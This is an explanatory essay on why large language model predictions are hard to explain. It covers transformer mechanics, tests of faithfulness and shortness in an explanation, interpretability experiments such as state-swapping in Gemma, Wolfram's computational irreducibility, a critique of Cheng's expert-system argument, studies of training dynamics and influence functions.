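# Why the Predictions of Large Language Models Resist Step-by-Step Explanation

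## What would count as explaining a language model's prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Chat assistants write by making this prediction over and over. The network consists of a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training program adjusted until the predictions matched real text well. Anyone who has the weights can read them all and record every activation, which is any intermediate number the network computes while processing a sentence. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain plus an electrode for each neuron. But for most predictions, nobody can say why the model produced that word and not another.

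People disagree about whether this will change, and part of their disagreement is about what the word "explain" asks for.

### From a prompt to a word

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports that Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model from Google, gave "Austin" a probability of 92% when prompted with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Like most current language models, Gemma is a transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer gets from text to prediction.

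Software first cuts the prompt into about ten tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks. It then uses a lookup table to replace each token with a vector, which in this Gemma model is a list of 2,560 numbers. At this point the vector for "Dallas" is the same as in any other sentence.

The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, 34 of them in this model, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. It contains several "heads" working in parallel. For each token, a head scores that token against itself and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average. If x_j is the current vector at token j, and A_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, the head adds

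W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j

to the vector at token i, where W_V and W_O are matrices of learned parameters. A head draws only on the current and earlier tokens, so nothing computed at "Dallas" can depend on the "is" that follows it, while the "is" at the end can draw on the whole prompt.

The other part of the layer is a set of neurons that processes each token's vector separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and passes the result through a non-linear function (in the simplest case, one that replaces negative values with zero). The layer then adds a weighted combination of the neurons' outputs to the vector.

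Both parts add to the vector they read rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers below have written. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel through which layer 20 can read what layer 5 wrote, unless a layer in between has subtracted it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token by one more matrix, which yields a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into next-token probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. One run from text to probabilities is called a forward pass. To write longer text, the software picks a token (the most probable one, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), appends it to the prompt and runs the network again.

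### Why a full record is not yet an explanation

Every one of these steps is ordinary arithmetic, so a complete trace of a prediction can be saved. Its length is easy to estimate. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates that a forward pass takes roughly 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, plus a term that grows with the length of the text and stays small for short prompts. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, derives the factor of two by counting one multiplication and one addition for each weight.

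*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open family of language models, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters and therefore performs about 64 billion operations per token. A person who read one operation per second without stopping would need a little over 2,000 years to read the operations for one token, and about 20,000 years for the Dallas prompt, which has about ten tokens.

The trace would be hard to use even if someone could read all of it. Its entries would take the form "multiply 0.017 by −1.42 and add the result to the total", and none would mention Texas or show which of the 64 billion steps affected the answer. If the prompt had named Oakland instead of Dallas, most of the numbers from that token onwards would have been different, so the old trace would be little help in guessing the new answer.

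Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, make the same point about networks that recognise images or play Go. They grant that the weights and elementary operations completely describe such a network, but observe that nobody who has this description feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. People who ask what explains a prediction want an explanation they can understand. The trace might still count as an explanation for a reader much faster than any human, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that some superhuman intelligence might understand a network that people never will.

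### Four things people call an explanation

The trace is one candidate, and a short algorithm is another. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules for a player never to lose. Go has no known short set of rules for judging a position, and any small set leaves out much that would improve play. For the Dallas prompt, a short algorithm might be to find the state that contains the city, then find that state's capital. If the network really follows those steps, this algorithm is a narrative explanation of its output, meaning an account of the network's steps that is in human terms and much shorter than the full computation.

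Another kind of answer describes how the network was trained. It began with random weights. A program had it predict the next word in texts trillions of times, and after each attempt adjusted the weights to make the correct word slightly more probable. Presumably many of those texts named Austin as the capital of Texas. This history helps explain where the ability came from, but not whether the network, on this occasion, went through an intermediate step like "Texas" or used a stored link between Dallas and Austin.

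Finally, some people accept a rule that predicts behaviour as an explanation. "Asked this question about an American city, Gemma names the right state capital" is such a rule, but a poor one, since Zahedi and colleagues got correct answers for only 25 of their 46 American cities. They also noticed that in most of the errors the model names the state instead of its capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa. Adding that observation improves the rule, which still doesn't refer to anything inside the network.

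These candidates also differ in scope. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions that researchers have pursued at different times: why a model made one particular decision, and how it solves a whole class of problems. A trace addresses only the first question. An algorithm or a predictive rule is usually meant to answer the second, and it explains a particular decision by applying that general answer.

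### Tests of an explanation

Most importantly, an explanation should be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes as well as what it outputs. "The model recalled that Dallas is in Texas" may only describe how a person would reach the answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points to published cases where a plausible account of a network's workings turned out to be incomplete or invented.

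An account can be faithful but incomplete. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the Dallas prompt and found evidence of both a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut that skips the intermediate step. An account that mentions only the route through Texas leaves out the shortcut, which also contributes to the answer.

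The shortness of an explanation can be measured in at least three ways, which can rank the same explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list the number of entities an explanation posits, the number of bits needed to write it down given what the reader already knows, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it. None of these measures guarantees that an explanation is intelligible, meaning that a person can follow it and knows what its terms refer to. Lillicrap and Kording point out that engineers can compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, to around 100,000 adjustable numbers. This is very short by the standards of the field, but it makes the networks no easier for a person to understand.

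A good explanation should also predict the model's behavior on new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish fitting old data from predicting new data using two probabilities. Let E be the explanation, x_T the observations available to the person who devised it, and x_I the observations made later. Accuracy is P(x_T | E), and what they call fruitfulness is P(x_I | E). Someone who has looked at enough prompts can nearly always find an explanation with high accuracy, so later observations are needed to expose a bad one.

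The trace is faithful and complete by construction, but it is far too long to follow, and predicting the output for a new prompt means running the network again. The training recipe is short and intelligible (the training data are neither), but it doesn't describe the steps of a particular forward pass, so there is hardly anything to check for faithfulness. A behavioural rule can be short, clear and right about new prompts without describing the mechanism. Only a short algorithm could in principle pass all of these tests, and researchers disagree about whether such algorithms exist for most of what a language model does.

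### Features, circuits, probes and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the search for algorithms inside trained networks. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding in this field as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

The basic unit of description is the feature, a property of the input or upcoming output that the network represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, treats features as directions in activation space. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in a vector, and it can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features associated with Texas that is active on the Dallas prompt. Researchers seldom find such features in single neurons,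 which tend to respond to several unrelated things. They usually attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so they extract features with auxiliary networks such as sparse autoencoders.

A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together carry out a task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines it as a subgraph of the network's computation graph whose components researchers hypothesise to drive the behaviour. In the proposed circuit for the Dallas case, roughly, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate features for saying the name of a capital, and both paths lead to features for saying "Austin". A common way to test this hypothesis is to hold everything outside the circuit at constant values and see whether the model still gives the answer.

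To find out whether a network represents some property, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input. For example, one could record Gemma's vectors at the names of a thousand American cities, label each vector with the right state, and train a classifier on half of them. If it then predicts the correct state for the other half, the vectors contain information about the state. This result doesn't show whether the network uses that information, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

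An intervention addresses that gap by changing an activation and watching the output. Zahedi and colleagues took the vector h at the token "Dallas" after layer 21 and replaced it with

h′ = h − (h·t) t + 4 |h·t| c,

where t and c are directions of unit length for "Texas" and "California". The edit removes whatever the vector holds along the Texas direction and adds four times that amount along the California direction. Everything else in the vector stays as it was. The model then answered "Sacramento", with a probability of 89%. Across 40 such swaps between American states the answer changed to the new state's capital 92% of the time, and random edits never had this effect.

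The same experiment shows that reading a model's intermediate vectors and changing them can lead to different conclusions. Zahedi and colleagues used a "lens", which translates these vectors into words, and from layer 23 on it also found "Texas" at the final token, "is". Swapping the state there produced the new capital in at most 8% of cases, and on the Dallas prompt it made the model say "California". The capital therefore seems to depend on the state at only one of the two places where the lens finds it. However, the swap tests a single direction per word, averaged over many contexts, and the network could encode the state at the last token in some other way. For foreign cities, the lens usually found the capital at the final token no later than the country, which looks like a memorised shortcut. Yet swapping the country at the city's name redirected the answer 98% of the time. Perhaps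 Gemma has both a shortcut and a step-by-step route, as Claude appears to.

### Four positions

The Dallas prompt is a favourable case, chosen because a person can guess the steps in advance. There are roughly four views on what to expect for predictions in general.

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that we cannot expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained network does, because there is mostly no quicker way to find the result of its computations than to run them. He thinks we can expect to find only limited pockets of regularity.

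According to Lillicrap and Kording, the parts of a network that people can understand, at least for now, are the architecture, the objective and the learning rule used to produce it.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand.

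*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a pragmatic stance under which an explanation only has to help people predict or manipulate the network, no matter how much of the computation it leaves out.

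## The view that no general explanation exists

Wolfram's argument about neural networks grew out of his work on cellular automata, which are some of the simplest programs that can produce complicated output. The kind he uses most starts with a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). A fixed rule computes each cell of the next row from the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Two of the 256 possible rules, rule 90 and rule 30, are enough to explain his central idea, computational irreducibility.

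### A rule with a shortcut and a rule without a known one

Call the left neighbour p, the cell itself q and the right neighbour r. Rule 90 sets the new cell to p XOR r, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. Rule 30 sets it to p XOR (q OR r). From a single black cell, the first rows are:

```
row        rule 90                 rule 30
 0            1                       1
 1          1 0 1                   1 1 1
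 2        1 0 0 0 1               1 1 0 0 1
 3      1 0 1 0 1 0 1           1 1 0 1 1 1 1
 4    1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1       1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

In each row of rule 90, every second cell is white. Without those cells, row 4 reads 1 0 0 0 1, which matches the binomial coefficients 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 if odd numbers count as 1 and even numbers as 0. In general, the k-th remaining entry of row t (counting from k = 0) is the parity of C(t,k). Wolfram explains in *A New Kind of Science and the Future of Mathematics* that this happens because the rule adds neighbours and keeps only the parity, which is also how one builds Pascal's triangle modulo 2.

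C(t,k) is odd exactly when every position that has a 1 in the binary form of k also has a 1 in the binary form of t. Row 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary. Entry 8 is 1000, and its single 1 matches a 1 in the row number, so the cell is black. Entry 12 is 1100, which has a 1 where the row number has a 0, so the cell is white. Finding each color this way requires comparing ten digits, whereas running the rule down to row 1,000 takes about a million cell updates.

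The central column of rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, according to MathWorld. Nobody knows a method for finding the thousandth cell that is comparable to the digit test for rule 90. The obvious way to find cell n is to run the rule, which takes a number of updates proportional to n².

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible when nobody can predict its behaviour without going through almost as many steps of computation as the system itself. This definition allows for degrees of irreducibility. In 2019, in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, he offered a prize for determining whether finding cell n always takes effort at least proportional to n. He calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary and doesn't doubt that some method takes less effort than n², so a process can be more or less irreducible.

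Rule 90 is clearly reducible by this definition. Wolfram strongly suspects that rule 30 is not, but he has no proof. His evidence is that statistical tests find only apparent randomness in the column, and that he tried without success to train a neural network to predict it. Some easier questions also remain open. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that the column never settles permanently on one colour, but whether it ever starts repeating a longer pattern is still unknown.

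Other parts of the same pattern are easy to predict. The diagonals that run parallel to its edges become periodic, and Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, gives a formula for the eighth one from the right. Its cell in row n is the parity of

C(n+10, 14) + C(n+1, 9) + C(n, 16),

so three digit tests settle it for any n, and the values repeat every 32 rows. Wolfram calls such an aspect of an irreducible process a pocket of reducibility. This one doesn't yield a shortcut for the central column, because each step down the column lands on a new diagonal. Nersissian proves that the periods grow without limit as the diagonals get further from the edge, and finding the formula for each diagonal takes work of its own.

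Wolfram generalises from such cases with his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that nearly all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple carry out computations of equal sophistication. A person or machine trying to predict such a system is then no more sophisticated than the system itself, and has no general way to work out what it will do in fewer steps than the system takes. Wolfram concludes that almost any such system will tend to be irreducible. The principle is a conjecture, and his argument about neural networks depends on it.

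### Wolfram's minimal models of learning

In his August 2024 essay on machine learning, Wolfram starts by training an ordinary fully connected network of about 100 parameters, in the usual way, to reproduce a function of one variable that has jumps. The network learns the function, but how it gets from the intermediate values to the final one looks very complicated. Training again with different random numbers produces a different network.

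Wolfram then removes most of the connections, so that each neuron takes input from at most two others and the network forms a mesh. The mesh still learns the function, and all its internal values fit in one picture, though he finds it hard to tell from the picture what is going on.

Next he gives up continuous numbers and replaces the network with a "rule array", a grid of black and white cells in which each position uses one of two cellular automaton rules. The choice of rule at each position serves as a weight. To train the array, a program changes one choice at random, runs the array, and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

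The first task is to make a pattern start from one black cell and die out after exactly 50 steps, using only rules 4 and 146. The search succeeds easily, and different random sequences lead to different solutions. A few solutions need only a handful of mutations, but most are tangled patterns that seem to end at step 50 by luck.

Yet this task has a simple solution. Under rule 4 a lone black cell stays where it is, and under rule 146 it turns white, so one can use rule 4 everywhere except at a single position in the right row, which uses rule 146. That array is easy to understand, but Wolfram points out that repeated mutation normally won't find it.

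The second task is to compute the function from the start of the essay. The position of a black cell in the top row encodes the input, and the position of one in the bottom row gives the output. After 50,000 mutations, the array came close to computing the function. Other random sequences of mutations produced other arrays, nearly all of them accurate, and Wolfram could identify no mechanism in any of them.

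He also ran an array on every possible top row, including the many that encode no number. The most common outcome was an empty bottom row, and the next most common were the two values that the function takes. He found no simple description of which top rows lead to which outcome, and small changes to the top row had effects that looked random.

Wolfram also compares the arrays found by the search with one he engineers. All of them compute rule 30's update formula using AND and XOR operations. He writes out the formula and lays it onto a grid, which produces an array that a reader can follow with the formula at hand. This array is considerably larger than the smallest possible ones and those the search finds, but he sees no obvious structure in the smaller arrays.

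### What he concludes

Wolfram thinks training finds a program that "happens" to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism. The search can succeed because simple programs produce such a variety of complicated behaviour. In his account, irreducibility supplies the variety and effective randomness that keep the search from getting stuck, but it also means there is no shorter description of what the finished system does. We can trace every step and confirm that the system works, but he doesn't expect to find a high-level reason why.

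He concludes from this that there is a trade-off between power and understandability. We can know in advance what a system will do only if it is reducible, and a reducible system can't use the full power of computation. He thinks machine learning probably couldn't have had its successes if its systems had been required to be understandable.

Wolfram compares two ways to build a wall. A builder can make bricks shaped to fit together, or can pick up stones that are lying around and fit them together as well as possible. The stone wall has its particular pattern because those were the stones available. Wolfram thinks most questions about why a trained network works as it does have this kind of answer.

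Wolfram makes an exception for pockets of reducibility. In the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science*, he says that every irreducible system has infinitely many of them and that science consists largely of finding them. For example, nobody can follow the motion of the molecules in a gas, but the gas as a whole obeys simple laws. Large machine learning systems also show regularities, such as smooth curves of error against training time. Wolfram is unsure whether these regularities reveal anything about how a network processes information, and compares them to an EEG, a recording of the brain's overall electrical activity.

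The exception makes his position more moderate than it first sounds, but also harder to test. In the state-swapping experiment on Gemma, replacing "Texas" with another state usually changed the answer to that state's capital. This doesn't refute him, since he can call it a pocket. He mainly disagrees with people who look for readable mechanisms about how much of a network's behaviour the pockets cover, and his essay doesn't estimate this.

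### Do the experiments support the conclusion?

Wolfram judges that his arrays are irreducible mostly by looking at pictures of them. He sees no pattern and infers that they contain what "we can expect to be" irreducible processes. But some things look complicated and still have shortcuts. One of his own examples, from the prize announcement, is a table of the powers of 3 in base 6, which a cellular automaton generates row by row. The table looks complex, but repeated squaring gives the digits of 3ⁿ in about log n multiplications instead of n.

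Wolfram answers this in his book, which is on the Wolfram Science site. He reports finding one class of systems that look complicated but are reducible, and he strongly suspects that such systems are very rare. He may be right about programs in general. However, training selects a network for producing particular outputs rather than picking a program at random, and those outputs may have a pattern of their own.

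Someone who knows the function that the array learned can predict its output on a valid input without running it. In that sense the array is reducible on exactly the inputs it was trained for, however complicated its internal steps are. Wolfram found it hard to summarise how the array reaches its output and what it does with meaningless inputs. Irreducibility, as he defines it, concerns predicting an outcome, while a narrative explanation describes the steps that lead to it. Drawing a conclusion about explanation from a claim about prediction therefore needs an extra premise, roughly that when a network's output has a short description, its steps usually don't. The experiments support that premise for rule arrays, but whether it holds for networks trained on language is a separate empirical question.

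The search method may also cause some of the mess. It makes random mutations and keeps every one that does no harm, so changes with no function can pile up. In one run with a target of 30 steps, the search kept 780 of 1,705 mutations, and for long stretches the accepted mutations did not change the lifetime. Language models learn by gradient descent, which computes the direction to move each weight to reduce the error and then adjusts all the weights together. This could favour different solutions, and researchers have recovered readable algorithms from a few small networks trained this way.

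In his essay, Wolfram tried a version of "steepest descent" on rule arrays, in which the program tests every possible single change and makes the best one. On the survival task, starting from a uniform array, this method took what he calls a very "mechanical" path to a solution, but on the function task it nearly always got stuck. So for at least one task, changing the search method and starting point replaced an opaque process with an orderly one.

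Wolfram's best answer is that his essay begins with networks trained by standard methods, and these look complicated too. He also argues that the details of a learning system matter little, since so many different systems can learn. But if two systems can learn the same function, it doesn't follow that their representations of it are equally unreadable. The essay even contains a readable example, a network with a single layer of neurons whose output is a sum of ramps, one from each neuron. Wolfram shows the function taking shape as he adds the ramps one at a time.

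Wolfram's small models are tiny compared with a language model with billions of parameters, and their tasks are to count to 50 or to compute a simple function. Language has far more structure for a network to exploit, and Wolfram suspects that chatbots work because human language has regularities nobody had clearly identified. He also built a tiny transformer and trained it by random mutation. It continued a sine wave well beyond the training data but failed on a more complicated mathematical curve. He expects some reducible features to become more obvious as the number of components grows, as happens with a gas. If so, his small models could be a poor guide to large ones, though the large ones may be just as tangled and harder to inspect.

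The objection I find hardest to dismiss on Wolfram's behalf comes from his own account of what learning systems are bad at.

He says that when a task is irreducible, machine learning typically can't get every step right. The Wolfram Institute essay reports a test of this, in which a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters received 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's evolution and had to predict how new patterns would continue. The network predicted simple behaviour well, but its predictions of complicated behaviour were often only vaguely right, with small errors in the details that grew as the pattern continued.

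If networks succeed mainly where a task has regularities, then short methods may exist for much of what they do well, and a network might be using them. Wolfram replies that a network can use irreducible computations internally even when the task doesn't require them. The 50-step pattern is a clear example, since a one-position solution exists and the search doesn't find it. This is a good reply, but it shows only what can happen. It doesn't establish how much irreducible computation a transformer can fit into one forward pass, given its fixed number of layers.

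The same example weakens the case for a trade-off between power and understandability. The hand-built array is understandable and does the 50-step task perfectly. In the AND and XOR case, the readable array is larger but computes the same function. These comparisons show that readable solutions can be larger or harder for a search to find, which is a disadvantage in practice, but they don't show that understandable systems are unable to do what opaque ones do.

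### A stronger claim from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reaches a more extreme conclusion by a different route. Cheng notes the similarity to Wolfram's intuition but makes no use of irreducibility. The argument relies instead on expert systems, which were the dominant approach to artificial intelligence in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists, wrote their knowledge down as IF-THEN rules, and had a computer apply them. The proof runs as follows:

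1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models, as decades of experience show.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

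Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly those that no such rules can capture.

The argument is weakest in the move from step 3 to step 4. Step 3 covers every possible set of readable rules, while the evidence for step 4 comes from the rule sets that people managed to write. Those attempts failed partly because specialists can't put much of what they know into words. Researchers might still find a better set of rules by extracting it from a trained network instead of interviewing specialists, and that set could perhaps be far larger than any team could have written by hand.

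"Human-readable" is also ambiguous. If it means that a person can read each rule separately, then the network's own arithmetic qualifies, and that set of rules is exactly as capable as the model. If it means that a person can understand the whole set, then step 2 sets too high a standard for an explanation. "Find the state, then find its capital" explains a method, and it doesn't have to replace the model's stored knowledge of geography to do so.

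Even if the proof worked, it would show only that some capabilities can't be captured by the rules. Cheng's conclusion requires this to be true of every valuable capability, which doesn't follow. Cheng grants that expert systems succeeded in certain narrow domains, so rules can capture at least some valuable capabilities.

Cheng's second argument is meant to show that the obstacle is one of principle. It uses the story of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. His best wrist angle depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used before, and so on. Cheng calls this continuous coupling and holds that no number of separate IF-THEN rules can express it. On this view, a language model's parameters are coupled in the same way.

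But a short description of a continuously coupled system can exist. Newton's laws take only a few lines to describe planets that all pull on one another at once. Cheng classes Newtonian mechanics as an approximation that never quite reaches reality. That may be true, but an approximation can still explain a great deal. Wolfram's experiments also count against continuity as the cause. His rule arrays contain no continuous quantities, yet he still can't explain how they work, and his ordinary network kept working when he rounded its weights to discrete levels.

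Cheng also argues that machines can't supply the explanation, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a model from fully describing itself, and a larger model that explained a smaller one would itself need explaining. But Gödel's theorem limits what certain formal systems of arithmetic can prove, and Cheng doesn't show that explaining a network requires a proof of that kind. The regress is also avoidable, because people can check the larger model's explanation by using it to predict what the smaller model will do, even if they don't understand the larger model.

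Cheng says interpretability research can build local causal understanding and narrow the most dangerous blind spots. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's title. If researchers can work out the causes of even part of a valuable capability, then what is valuable and what is unexplainable are not exactly the same.

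## The view that the training process is the explanation

Lillicrap and Kording, like Wolfram, start from the fact that nobody can say how a large trained network reaches its outputs. But people wrote the training program and understand it well. On this view, the best available explanation of a network is an account of how it developed.

### Short code and long weights

Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies an architecture (how the layers connect), an objective (the error to reduce) and a learning rule (how to change the weights in response to errors). Students learn to understand such code in a course, and engineers can adapt it to other tasks. The trained network has millions of weights, and knowing them is of little use beyond the task the network already does.

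Nearly all the information in a network's weights comes from the training data rather than the code. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones in it. Nobody could derive these facts from a general principle. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects, each with its own collection of such facts, and a network that matches human performance has to store something comparable.

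So a short description of the network probably can't do the network's job. Lillicrap and Kording propose dividing the description into principles, which people can write down in full, and data, which nobody can summarise without losing what matters. Understanding the network then means understanding how the principles turn the data into a working system.

They are wary of the comparison with a gas, which Wolfram also uses. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose the effects of past events, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry effects from the animal's whole life. The weights of a trained network seem more like brain cells in this way.

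Lillicrap and Kording accept that a compact description may still be found. A useful one, they say, would let a programmer write a strong Go program without training it. They suggest trying to reach this kind of understanding of artificial networks, as Kording and a colleague had earlier tried to do with a microprocessor, and also looking for a proof that it is impossible.

The argument is stronger for a network's knowledge than for its procedures. A dictionary can't be summarized briefly, but one sentence can explain how to look up a word in it. As in the reply to Cheng, an explanation of a method doesn't have to contain all the facts that the method uses.

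### What a finished network can hide

The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra has a different reason for studying training, which is that she thinks a finished network can mislead people even where it seems easy to understand. In her Gradient essay *Interpretability Creationism*, she compares some of a network's structures to the human tailbone, which has lost its original function. Someone who sees only the final network may invent a purpose for a structure that no longer has one.

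One of Saphra's examples, in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), comes from networks that classify images. Some of their neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Networks perform better when researchers prevent these neurons from forming, even though they seem necessary for recognising cats. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, describes them as a remnant of early training.

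Experiments on the finished network don't fully remove the problem. Suppose switching off a neuron ruins a model's French. The neuron may perform a step in producing French, or other parts of the network may simply depend on its usual value. Switching it off may also put the network into a state that never occurred in training, where it can behave erratically.

Saphra suggests checking when a structure and an ability appear during training. If the structure causes the ability, they should appear together, and delaying the structure should delay the ability. Researchers have tested this in a masked language model, which learns to fill in missing words. Attention patterns that follow grammatical relations appeared shortly before the model improved on difficult grammar, and suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of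 the field.

Saphra offers the study of training as a supplement to the study of finished networks. She accepts that studying finished networks can establish simple claims, for example that a neuron is active when the input has a certain property.

### Watching structure form

Researchers study how a model develops by comparing checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. The best-known case is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", the head uses the first occurrence to make C more probable. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

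An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, which passes each token information about the one before it. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to supply this information directly. One-layer models, which otherwise never learn to use context in this way, then learned to do so, and deeper models learned sooner. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, this is evidence that the circuit's formation causes the ability to develop. Switching off the head after training shows only that the finished model relies on it for that ability.

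More recent work follows individual features. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared dictionary of 16,384 features. They estimated how much each feature helped each checkpoint choose verbs that agree with their subjects. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, accuracy on this task rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training.

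At 1 billion tokens, the important features included detectors for word fragments such as "-ans" and for the single noun "woman". By 286 billion tokens, many of these had faded, and features for prepositions, classes of plural nouns and nouns formed from verbs had become important. Much of this change happened after accuracy had levelled off, so two checkpoints can be equally accurate but work differently inside. Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand and estimated their importance with an approximation, so the details are less certain than the general trend.

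The overall error can also hide sudden changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped training examples whose errors changed in similar ways and found that particular skills improved abruptly while the overall error fell smoothly.

*Logic Before Language* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire skills in a broadly consistent order, even when their random starting weights or data mixtures differ. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) studies a transformer trained on an artificial language whose statistics are completely known. The transformer first uses pairs and triples of neighbouring symbols, and later represents the language's deeper structure in its middle layers.

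Other findings are harder to explain as a simple sequence of developmental stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages in the training of a small model, from common word pairs to induction heads, but researchers haven't identified what mainly changes in the fifth. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures how consistently the model OLMo-2-1B reuses the same components within a task. Reuse was 44–67% in the first 32 billion tokens, but 0–26% for most of the rest of the main training phase. A short account of how the model does a task may therefore fit an early checkpoint better than the finished model.

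### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Influence functions try to connect this history to a single prediction. They estimate how the prediction would change if one training example had counted for slightly more. Let z be the training example, q the text whose prediction we want to explain, and θ* the trained weights. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation. The influence of z on q is

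I(z, q) = −∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Each gradient ∇L measures how the loss on one text changes as each weight changes. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss rises when the weights move from their trained values. Giving z a small extra weight ε in the training loss changes the loss on q by about ε · I(z, q). Removing one of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n.

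A toy model with one weight θ completes "The capital of Texas is" with "Austin" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and otherwise with "Houston". Of its ten training texts, eight have "Austin" and two have "Houston", so training settles at p = 0.8. There, the gradient of the loss is p − 1 = −0.2 for an "Austin" text and p = 0.8 for a "Houston" text, and its second derivative, H, is p(1 − p) = 0.16.

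The influence of one "Houston" text on the loss for "Austin" is −(−0.2)(0.8)/0.16 = 1. Removing that text should lower the loss by 0.1, which raises p to about 88.4%. Retraining on the other nine texts gives 8/9, or 88.9%. For an "Austin" text, the influence is −0.25. Removing it should lower p to 78.0%, and retraining without it gives 77.8%.

The estimates are good for single texts but not for groups. If we add up the estimated effects of removing each of the eight "Austin" texts, we get a p of about 65%. But removing all eight would reduce p to zero, because only "Houston" texts would remain. The answer depends entirely on the eight texts together, even though removing any one of them would change p very little.

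The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that H has an inverse, and neither usually holds for real networks. For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion rows and columns, so researchers need approximations. With the usual fixes, the formula estimates the effect of adjusting the existing network while keeping it close to its present weights and outputs, which can differ from the effect of retraining it without the example.

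Influence functions applied to language models often find training texts that are relevant in unexpected ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a request to translate a passage about a dog and a frisbee into Chinese. The influential text was about a pop star, but it consisted of English sentences followed by rough Chinese translations.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the method more strictly. They trained one set of small models on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. When only the model trained on the full corpus had learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether the influence scores pointed to the removed sentences.

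For quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten sentences that influence functions ranked highest contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, although an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, influence functions reached at most 35% with one corpus and 26% with another. Many of the remaining sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself". For facts, most of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects.

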